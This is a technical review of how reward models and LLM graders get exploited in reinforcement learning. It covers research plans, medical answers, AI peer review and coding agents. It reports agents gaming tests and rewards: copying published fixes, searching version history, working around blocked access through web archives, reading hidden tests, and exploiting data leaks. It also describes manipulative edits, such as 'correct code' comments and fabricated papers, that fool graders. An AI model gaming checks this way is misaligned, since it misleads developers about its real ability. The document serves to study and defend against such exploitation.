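A gate that gives the judged reward only to responses that pass the analytic check also carries over that check's errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a policy trained with GRPO against a faulty answer checker. At the start, more than half of the policy's responses were wrong but accepted. During training, the share of responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. With that checker as the gate, almost all of the judged reward would go to wrong answers. A check can also be too strict. One rule-based checker that Tao and colleagues tested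 hardly ever accepted a wrong answer, but it recognised only 10.1% of the right ones, so a gate built on it would withhold the judged reward from about nine in ten correct responses.

The last problem is that a strict gate provides little training signal on hard tasks. With such a gate, Qwen2.5-1.5B would learn nothing from about four in five DAPO-MATH prompts. More attempts per prompt help. At a 10% pass rate, the chance that all of them fail drops from 43% with eight attempts to 19% with sixteen. Partial credit in the analytic component also helps. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests that a program passed, but gave the length bonus only if it passed them all. The policy could then learn from a partly working program without being rewarded for its brevity.

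### Choosing a method

If the analytic check is reliable and the policy passes it reasonably often, the best-supported choice is a gate that rewards passing and adds the judged score only to outputs that pass. The other methods suit particular problems with the check, the grader or the difficulty of the tasks.

| Method | When every attempt fails | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
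| Weighted sum under GRPO | The grader decides alone, whatever its weight | The policy solves most prompts and the components have similar spreads | The component with the larger spread dominates |
| Weighted sum without the division | The grader decides, but its weight limits the update | A small weight has to stay small | The larger spread still dominates, and the policy may never learn a weak component |
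| Separate normalisation, then weights | The grader decides, but its weight limits the update | The components have very different scales and the grader is reliable | It amplifies small or random differences in the grader's scores |
| Gate with a bonus for judged quality | No update | The check is accurate and passes are fairly common | Padding still pays among passing answers |
| Separate advantage among passing answers | No update | The policy often passes, but the quality of its passing work varies | It gives a flawed grader more influence over passing answers |
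| Rescaling within passes and failures (HERO) | The model's scores rank the failures | The check rejects many correct answers | The policy can exploit the model on hard prompts |
| Model scores only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | The model's scores rank the reasoning steps | Passes are too rare to learn from | The policy can exploit the model on hard prompts |
| Constraint on the judged score | Under GRPO, the multiplier cancels | A reference grader can show where real improvement stops | The target needs a separate run and may change with the grader |
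| Saturating transform | Under GRPO, the division restores small differences | Selection, or training without the division | It offers little protection under ordinary GRPO |

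## Exploited graders in scientific tasks

Much of the evidence on combining rewards comes from mathematics and coding. In science, researchers cannot carry out every research plan or repeat every experiment, so they look for exploitation by comparing the training grader with stronger graders or human experts. In most of these studies, the reward comes almost entirely from a grader, so they provide more evidence about the grader scores in a mixed reward than about how those scores interact with computed metrics.

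### Research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. Language models extracted a research goal and ten rubric items from each of several thousand published papers. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans and also received the rubric, which made grading easier than planning. For each item, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines on matters such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. The item counted as met only if the grader found no violation.

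The reward was

reward = (rubric items met ÷ rubric items) − penalty

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise.

This reward is mixed only in a narrow sense. A perfect plan of 751 words scores 0, the same as a short plan that meets none of the rubric items, so the computed part works as a hard limit. The untrained model already followed the format more than 99% of the time, and the grader alone determined the score of plans within the limit. Goel and colleagues added the length penalty because plans had become much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each rubric item, and LLM graders also tend to favour length.

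Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair and had 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Criterion | Comparisons in which experts preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
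| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. This is good evidence that a judged reward can improve scientific work, even when the grader is no stronger than the policy. However, the experts judged only the written plans, which nobody carried out.

The table also shows that experts found the trained model's plans less feasible and somewhat less clear to execute. The reward did account for feasibility, since one of the grader's seven guidelines covered cost and effort, but the grader judged it badly. During training, it rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, which served as a reference grader, rated them as decreasingly so.

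Claude's overall score began to diverge from the training grader's later, at about step 120, while the training grader's kept rising. Plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was inflating the training grader's scores. They used the checkpoint from step 100 for their main results, including the plans that the experts read, so the plans had already become less feasible before the overall scores diverged. A developer who compares only total scores with a reference grader's can miss such a decline, so it is worth comparing the scores on each criterion.

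Goel and colleagues found that small models graded too leniently, so they told their grader to list a plan's weaknesses before marking any items. This made the grader stricter and brought its marks closer to Claude's, but it still couldn't judge cost reliably.

The evidence for exploitation after step 120 comes from Claude alone, because the experts saw no later plans. Frontier models are an imperfect substitute for experts on this task. The majority verdict of three such models agreed with the experts' consensus at a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

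Training on medical goals improved machine-learning plans by 15%, as graded by the frontier models. The policy may have learned to plan better in general, or only habits that graders score highly in any field. Experts checked only the model trained on machine-learning goals, so the medical results don't show which happened.

A reward for research ideas is even less grounded in measurement. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a grader to predict which of two papers had more citations, given their titles and abstracts. The 30-billion-parameter version was right on 82.7% of pairs. They then used such a grader to train a policy that proposes ideas. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the other ideas for the same prompt. This reward comes entirely from the grader's judgments and doesn't test whether an idea would work. A policy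 could raise it by finding better ideas or by learning to write abstracts that resemble those of highly cited papers.

### Science and medical answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also used a reward based only on LLM grader scores, but they measured exploitation much more closely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three reference graders from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

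Judged against the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively.

To follow exploitation during training, they looked at the criteria that the policy had just started to satisfy, at least according to its training grader. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Then

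exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference graders reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the data-analysis agent has gained credit since the last checkpoint for explaining how it treated missing values (weight 3) and for naming the main limitations (weight 2). If all three reference graders reject the first and at least one accepts the second, the exploitation rate is 3/5, or 60%.

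| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A larger policy did not help. With the weak grader in medicine, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate counts only new credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward is undeserved. The rate can rise because genuine improvements run out while the grader keeps giving mistaken credit, and the panel's scores suggest that this partly explains the increase. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450.

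Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. Training with the weak grader raised the policy's score from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, but the score then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, the policy ended at 0.316. The training reward did not show the weak-grader peak, but a signal computed from the policy's own probabilities did.

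### Three recurring errors

Across the four runs, the training graders credited 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each mistake in one sentence and then sorted the descriptions into three types. The last column below applies each type to the data-analysis report.

| Error | Share | Typical case | In the data-analysis report |
|---|---|---|---|
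| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three explained items, and the answer only mentions several | The rubric asks for the error and its uncertainty, and the report gives only the error |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | The answer never makes the required statement, but the grader infers it from context | The report says that the data were "cleaned", and the grader infers that the script dropped incomplete rows |
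| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The answer discusses the right topic without making the specific claim | The report mentions missing values without explaining how the analysis treated them |

The first type is surprising because it occurred despite an instruction in the grading prompt to reject a criterion if any part was missing, unless the criterion only listed examples.

The strong grader made about one seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions for both. These proportions hardly changed during training. The policy produced more and more of the kinds of text that graders had misread from the start, and doesn't seem to have discovered new ways to exploit them. An audit before training is therefore more useful, since the errors it finds in a rubric grader are likely to be the ones that matter later.

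Language models produced both the verdicts and the categories, so errors that all the models share would not show up. As a check, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on a different set of answers. The panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' with an F1 score of about 80 out of 100. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as similar to the agreement between human experts. Each of the four set-ups had only one training run.

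### Accurate grading with an incomplete rubric

To separate gaps in the rubric from errors by the grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference graders compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the untrained model. The graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without seeing the rubric.

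| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including certain content. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Nobody can list every way an answer might be false, misleading or irrelevant, though it is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain.

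The policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. It met 42.5% of the criteria that required content, up from 27.6%, while its performance on the other criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which take one sentence and require almost no medical knowledge.

The false claims seem to have come mainly from the extra length. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false didn't rise. The policy was probably about as reliable per sentence as before, but it wrote far more sentences. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training a policy on a more balanced rubric.

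All three graders observed a drop in factual correctness, but the comparison without the rubric was arguably not neutral. Its prompt told the graders to look for false claims, to score conciseness, and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Someone who wanted every relevant fact might prefer the trained model, and no human readers compared the two, though that preference wouldn't excuse the drop in correctness.

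Overall quality still fell less with a stronger grader. In medicine, it fell by about 2.3 points with the weak grader and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points with the weak grader and about 0.3 with the strong one. Gaps in the rubric probably account for a good part of the remaining decline.

The research-plan study suggests one way to limit this problem. Its 750-word limit prevented the policy from collecting rubric items by writing at length. Mahmoud and colleagues had only a technical cap of 2,000 tokens, and in their study conciseness suffered more than any other quality. The tasks and evaluators differ too much for a fair comparison, but a word count is among the easiest analytic components to add.

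Second, the grader looked for faults in how a plan addressed each item. In tests with a smaller policy, Goel and colleagues removed this step, so the grader only marked whether the plan addressed the item. Claude judged that the trained policy's plans met 19.8% of rubric items, compared with 29.7% when the grader also looked for faults during training.

### Papers rewritten to please AI reviewers

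Some conferences now use AI reviewers, which are LLM graders that score a paper on the conference's own review form. Four studies from 2026 tested whether rewriting a paper could raise these scores. A language model edited the papers, often using the grader's comments as a guide. No model was trained, and the scores came only from LLM graders. The results are still useful to anyone designing a mixed reward, because the edits did not change the experiments or their results. They show how far grader scores can rise while metrics computed from the experiments would stay the same.

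*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) rewrote each of 60 papers once. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) revised more than 500 papers over up to eight rounds and kept a new version only if its reviews improved. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. Its main results cover 80 papers that conferences had rejected. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) ran ten rounds of cosmetic edits on 984 papers about language processing.

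| Study | Edits | Effect on the grader's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | One rewrite of the whole text | +0.45 points out of 10 on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Repeated changes to framing and narrative | +1.21 points out of 10 on average, with a gain of at least one point for 75.1% of papers |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Repeated rephrasing of the abstract | A significant rise for about 38% of papers, averaging 0.88 or 1.31 points out of 10 depending on the grader |
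| Hatzel and colleagues | Repeated cosmetic edits | A rise for 36% of papers and a fall for 22% |

Some of the edits changed the scientific claims. Baumann and colleagues found that most changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations with no basis in the experiments. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three approaches. One deliberately exaggerated a paper's contribution, although the most successful one was meant to describe the paper faithfully.

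More optimisation against the grader produced larger gains. On one set of papers, a single rewrite raised Claude Sonnet 4's average score by 0.33 points, while the repeated revisions by Yang and colleagues raised it by 1.53. Changing how a paper presented its contribution worked better than polishing its sentences or tables. One paper went from 3 (reject) to 6 (weak accept) even though its two datasets, five methods and numerical results stayed the same.

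Li, Zhang and colleagues found that scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. If the graders had only been rewarding clearer writing, presentation scores would be expected to rise most. A rubric that scores scientific quality and writing separately therefore may not keep the two apart, because good presentation can influence the grader's marks on both.

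Yang and colleagues found that the grader's view of a paper's strengths improved in 86.1% of rounds, while its criticism became milder in only 68.4% and harsher in the rest. Criticism also became harsher in 15.8% of the rounds that raised the score. In those rounds, added praise outweighed faults that the grader had correctly identified. A single overall score, like a weighted sum, lets gains in one area offset losses in another.

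Hatzel and colleagues, however, also had the grader rescore the unedited papers, and 27% of the scores rose while 28% fell. Much of the change in the edited papers' scores was therefore noise, though the edits did shift scores upwards by a small but statistically significant amount. With a prompt based on the one Baumann and colleagues used, they found no significant effect.

Differences in method may explain part of this disagreement. Hatzel and colleagues carried edits forward whether or not the score had risen, whereas Yang and colleagues discarded edits that didn't raise it. Selection also affects the abstract study's 38% figure, which counts the best of three approaches. At a 5% significance threshold, three attempts per paper could produce an apparent success by chance for up to about 14% of papers.

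Rewriting also seems to have limits. Yang and colleagues found that scores for papers with real experimental gaps, such as results on only one dataset, usually levelled off at 5.0 to 5.5. In the study of abstracts, the best approach significantly raised scores for four of 20 *Nature Communications* papers with one grader and for only one with the other. Those papers are longer, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the grader read.

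Some of the rewritten papers may have been better than the originals. Hatzel and colleagues did not have human reviewers score both versions, which they point out would be necessary to settle this. A clearer account of the same experiment has some value, but when the score is used as a reward, the gain in score may be far larger than that value.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without doing any research, using invented data and several styles of misleading presentation. Three LLM graders, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers from the text alone. The score again came only from the graders, with no computed metric. The writing model received no feedback from them, so the results show how well fabricated work scores before any optimisation against the grader.

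Jiang and colleagues ran the graders on 200 real submissions to a 2025 conference and set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one came closest to reproducing the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. The looser one was the score above which human reviewers had accepted at least half of the papers. Fabricated papers that claimed exceptionally large improvements were the most successful, passing the stricter threshold 67.0% of the time and the looser one 82.0% of the time. Even the least successful style of fabricated paper passed 32.0% and 49.0% of the time, so it did about as well as real submissions.

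Depending on the style, at least one grader raised an integrity concern for 31% to 52% of the papers. Almost all of these concerns came from o3, which still gave accepting scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged.

In a test on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, asking the graders to check for fabrication raised the share of papers with at least one concern from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share accepted at the stricter threshold from 28% to 44%. The grader o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones. The other two graders did no better than guessing.

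These graders date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool. The problem with the scores isn't limited to these models, because a warning in any grader's comments affects training only if the reward code acts on it. For conferences, Jiang and colleagues recommend that no flagged paper be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. A reward could include a similar gate that blocks flagged work, but with a grader like o3 it would also block almost half of the honest work.

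In a mixed reward, an invented result in the report can't raise the computed accuracy. The agent can still claim to have run checks that it never ran, and an LLM grader would have to assess those claims from the text.

### Rewarding an experiment and its write-up together

There is little direct evidence on what happens when training optimises both an agent's experimental result and a grader's score for its write-up at once. The closest published set-ups each lack one part of this combination.

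*O-Researcher* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO to write research reports. Its reward combines a grader's score for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability with computed rewards for tool use and formatting. This mixed reward resembles the one that Zhu and colleagues used for DEEPRUBRIC. The computed rewards don't measure whether the findings are correct, so they can't offset a high grader score for a false claim.

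*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) comes closer on the experimental side. Its agents try to reproduce a figure that the developers have removed from a published paper. The grader is a coding agent running GPT-5.5, which applies a rubric with five parts:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the replication supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
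- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and avoided cheating

This grader can open the agent's workspace, read the complete record of its actions and use the same computing resources. This access would make it much harder to pass off a paper with invented data than in *BadScientist*. But the grader also judges the match between the two figures, so the reward has no separate experimental metric that persuasive text cannot influence.

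For now, the size of the problem in a mixed reward has to be estimated from studies of its parts. Yang and colleagues raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a scale from 1 to 10 without changing any results, which is about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the running example, where the judged component has a weight of 0.3, that would add 0.04 to the reward, slightly more than the 0.035 the agent gets for raising its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75. A rubric tied to a log of what the agent did should leave less room for such gains. Training could make them larger, since a policy makes thousands of attempts against the same grader, and these papers went through at most eight rounds of revision.

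## Exploited tests and graders in code tasks

Code is easier to check than a research plan because a script can run it against tests. But agents have found ways to pass tests without solving the task. Passing tests also doesn't mean the code is readable or well designed, so developers add a grader for those qualities.

### What tests leave to the grader

Cognition combines tests with quality rubrics because a policy rewarded only for passing tests has no incentive to write good code. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) describe such a policy's code as verbose, with far too much error handling.

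*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Cognition's later benchmark in which agents had to send every warning in a C++ project through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical either way, so no test of the program's behaviour can detect the difference. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, these messages will be split between two places.

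FrontierCode is a benchmark, not a training reward, but it divides the scoring much as a mixed reward would:

| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Tests, which a language model sometimes adapts to the agent's solution |
| Existing features still work, and the code follows the project's formatting rules | Shell commands |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Code runs them on the original, broken program, where they must fail |
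| The change stays within the task | Code checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with help from an LLM grader |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | An LLM grader reads the change |

Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

Two of these checks could be exploited in a training reward. A test that always fails would satisfy the third check, so the reward should also require the agent's tests to pass on its finished program. Adapting tests is useful because rigid ones reject good solutions over details such as a function's name. *SWE-RM* (2025) also notes that tests taken from real projects are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the issue. But adaptation puts a language model inside the analytic component, where a persuasive comment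 in the agent's code might influence which tests the code has to pass.

Before using its graders in training, Cognition has human experts look for ways around the tests and rubrics. Teo and colleagues report that several rounds of this exposed many gaps in the tests and significantly reduced false positives. They give no figures and say the method needs more research.

Each FrontierCode task's author first tries to pass the checks with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and Cognition's coding agent also suggests attacks. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the checks wrongly reject it. Finally, they write four solutions of different quality to confirm that the rubric separates their scores. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks. However, people can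 only try the attacks they think of, and a policy may produce others.

### A quality score added to a measured gain

Teo and colleagues don't say how they combine their scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, give a full formula for a related task. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to write "skills", short instruction files that tell a coding agent how to handle a recurring situation, such as a particular error message. The coding agent itself, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, stayed fixed. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for a skill was

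R = λQ + F × (V − b)

where Q is a grader's score for the skill's quality, V is the coding agent's test result with the skill, b is its average result without the skill, and λ is the weight on quality. F is the grader's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how closely the agent followed the skill. It is there to prevent a skill from getting credit for a success when the agent ignored it.

Suppose the agent solves a task in one of four attempts without the skill, so b is 0.25, and then solves it with the skill. The measured gain is 0.75. The reward includes all of that gain if the agent followed the skill completely, but only 0.15 if F is 0.2.

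The grader therefore also influences the computed part of the reward. If the agent fails with the skill, V − b is −0.25, but the penalty disappears if the grader marks the instructions as not followed. A policy could exploit this with advice so general that every successful run appears to follow it, such as "inspect the repository before editing". Li and colleagues don't report this happening.

A small λ doesn't always limit the grader's influence either. If none of the skills in a GRPO group changes the test result, Q alone determines the advantages, as a judged score does when every attempt fails. This may be common on hard tasks. Without skills, the coding agent solved only 7% of the held-out tasks that involved setting up Python projects.

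Even so, training improved the agent's measured performance:

| Skills given to the coding agent | Average pass rate | Pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 25.9% |
| From the model after imitation training | 34.5% | 24.7% |
| From the model after reinforcement learning | 40.4% | 36.5% |

Training did not include Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The average measured gain during the last stage of training rose from 0.004 in the first 20 steps to 0.158 in the last 20, while the quality score levelled off after about 100 steps.

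The results for the judged component are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini supplied both of the grader's scores and also generated the examples for the imitation stage. A rising Q could therefore mean that the skills were improving or that they were becoming more like what this model scores highly. The main experiments also don't include a policy trained on the measured gain alone, so they don't show how much the quality score contributed.

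### Edits that make graders accept wrong code

A grader's judgment of whether code works can affect its score even when the grader is asked only about readability. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily superficial edits change that judgment. The test set had 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem and all comments removed. Six language models graded each program from the problem description and the code, without running it.

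Next, the researchers made six kinds of edits that didn't change what the programs did. The table gives the share of incorrect Python programs that four of the graders accepted.

| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 49.0% | 48.2% | 34.7% | 41.9% |
| Comment saying that an expert wrote it | 39.2% | 39.8% | 18.7% | 16.5% |
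| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 44.6% | 48.2% | 31.0% | 18.1% |
| One unused function added | 32.8% | 43.2% | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Comment saying that a beginner wrote it | 29.0% | 32.2% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 17.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% | 7.0% |

The plain claim of correctness was the most effective edit overall, raising acceptance of wrong code for every grader in every language. Random variable names also usually raised it, although they make code harder for people to read. Comments describing the wrong task lowered acceptance of both wrong and correct code. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs fell from 84.7% to 60.5%.

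Adding one unused function had mixed effects, but adding more made incorrect programs considerably more likely to pass. With six, Gemini accepted 55% of the incorrect Python programs, up from 36.5%.

Moon and colleagues tried to reduce these effects by having Gemini write test cases and reason through how the program would handle them, without running them. The "correct code" comment then raised acceptance of wrong Python programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But Gemini also accepted fewer unedited correct programs, 63.8% instead of 79.7%. A mixed reward includes results from tests that were actually run, so the grader doesn't need to judge whether the code works.

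All six graders date from 2024 or early 2025, so these percentages don't describe current models. A developer can repeat the test on a new grader with little work, since a script can make every edit except the misleading task comments. Quality scores have to be tested separately, because Moon and colleagues asked the graders only for a verdict of correct or incorrect.

A script could also remove some of these opportunities before grading by stripping out comments and flagging unused functions, though Moon and colleagues didn't test this. Comments are part of good code, so the reward could score them separately, with the grader checking whether they match the program.

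### Shortcuts in the data

The computed metric can be just as misleading when an agent finds an easier way to raise it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven coding agents three machine-learning tasks, each with an optional shortcut. An agent could see its score on a public test set but not on a hidden one, where the shortcut didn't work.

In one task, several rows of data come from the same source, such as one person or device. The value to predict is

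value = part predictable from the features + offset for that source + noise

The three parts account for about 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance. A model can legitimately learn only the first part. But each source in the public test set also has four rows in the training data, and averaging their values gives a prediction that explains about 75% of the variance. This method doesn't work for new sources, which have no rows in the training data.

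The data-analysis agent from the running example could raise its accuracy score in the same way. If its dataset has several rows per patient and the developer holds out random rows, some patients will appear in both the training and held-out data. Holding out all of a patient's rows together prevents this overlap.

The second task had near-duplicate rows in the training and public test sets. In the third, the labels were random, so an agent could reliably beat 50% only by fitting its answers to the public test set. Two LLM graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged whether each run was reward hacking. On average, they flagged 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for random labels.

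Half of the runs had an additional rule that an improvement didn't count if it depended on a shortcut such as leaked data, duplicates or shared sources.

| Agent | Hacked without the rule | Hacked with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
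| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule clearly helped with GPT-5.4 but made little difference overall. Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Of the runs that did, 46.8% involved reward hacking. In a smaller test, making agents label each experiment as valid or invalid didn't help either.

These figures depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. The graders counted any submission that did well on the public test set and badly on the hidden one because of the planted shortcut, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Rows from the same source have almost identical features, so an ordinary model that predicts from similar rows would use the shortcut automatically. Still, in 59% of the runs that both graders called reward hacking, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid.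 For a developer, the agent's intent matters less than the fact that the reward would reinforce the shortcut either way.

### Agents that look up the fix

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that a project's developers have already fixed. An agent with internet access can look up the fix, and sometimes the fix is already in the project's version history on the agent's machine.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, checked 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that in 57% of the runs the agent found the published fix online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the version history. Of the runs that passed the tests, 63% had retrieved the answer. Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages:

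| Model | Standard set-up | Restricted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Opus 4.8 could probably have solved many of these problems without looking up the answer. It passed 87.1% of problems in the standard set-up, and 63% of those passes relied on retrieval. It therefore looked up the fix for about 55% of all problems and solved about 32% on its own. In the restricted set-up it solved 73%. If that includes everything it had previously solved on its own, it also includes about three-quarters of the problems for which it had used the published fix. A training reward based on the standard set-up would therefore reinforce looking up answers even on problems the policy can solve without them.

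This also happens during training. Poolside, an AI company, noticed that a model's SWE-Bench Pro score had jumped by 20% over a weekend during reinforcement learning, to about 64%. The model had been searching the project's version history for the fix, Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. After the team removed the history, agents tried to copy the project from GitHub, and when the team blocked GitHub, they looked in web archives and package registries. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also learned to read protected files and probe hidden tests during reinforcement learning.

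Adding a quality grader wouldn't discourage an agent from copying a published fix. The project's own developers wrote and approved that code, so it will probably pass the tests and score well for readability and style. Cursor also found a cruder exploit, in which an agent obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its program. A grader is more likely to help in this case, because the code passes the tests but looks wrong to anyone who reads it.

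### How much cheating varies between models

The tendency to cheat differs greatly between current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest and lowest rates among the 20 models:

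| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough; the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise.

Gray Swan also defines cheating differently from BAITBENCH, counting tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The low rates for the newest models therefore don't mean that they would avoid the statistical shortcuts in BAITBENCH, which tested older models. The rates also come from finished models, and further training on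 a flawed reward could teach a policy to cheat more.

Whether agents cheat also depends on what they know about the acceptance rule and each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A grader that catches a cheat therefore offers limited protection if other agents can still read the rejected solution.

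### Proving that a score is undeserved

A record of the agent's actions often contains direct proof of cheating on tests. In one of Poolside's examples, the agent searches the repository's history, opens the commit that contains the fix and describes it as exactly what it needs. A script can search the record for such commands. BAITBENCH's hidden test set provides a different kind of proof. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 in runs labelled as reward hacking and 0.012 in the others.

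A comment saying that the code is correct can raise an LLM grader's score without leaving evidence that it did. The comment is an ordinary line in a file, and a quality score of 0.8 looks the same whether or not the code deserves it. To measure the comment's effect, the developer has to remove it and grade the code again. If the score drops to 0.5, the comment added 0.3. This method only finds features that someone thought to remove, and because graders are inconsistent, each version may need to be graded several times.

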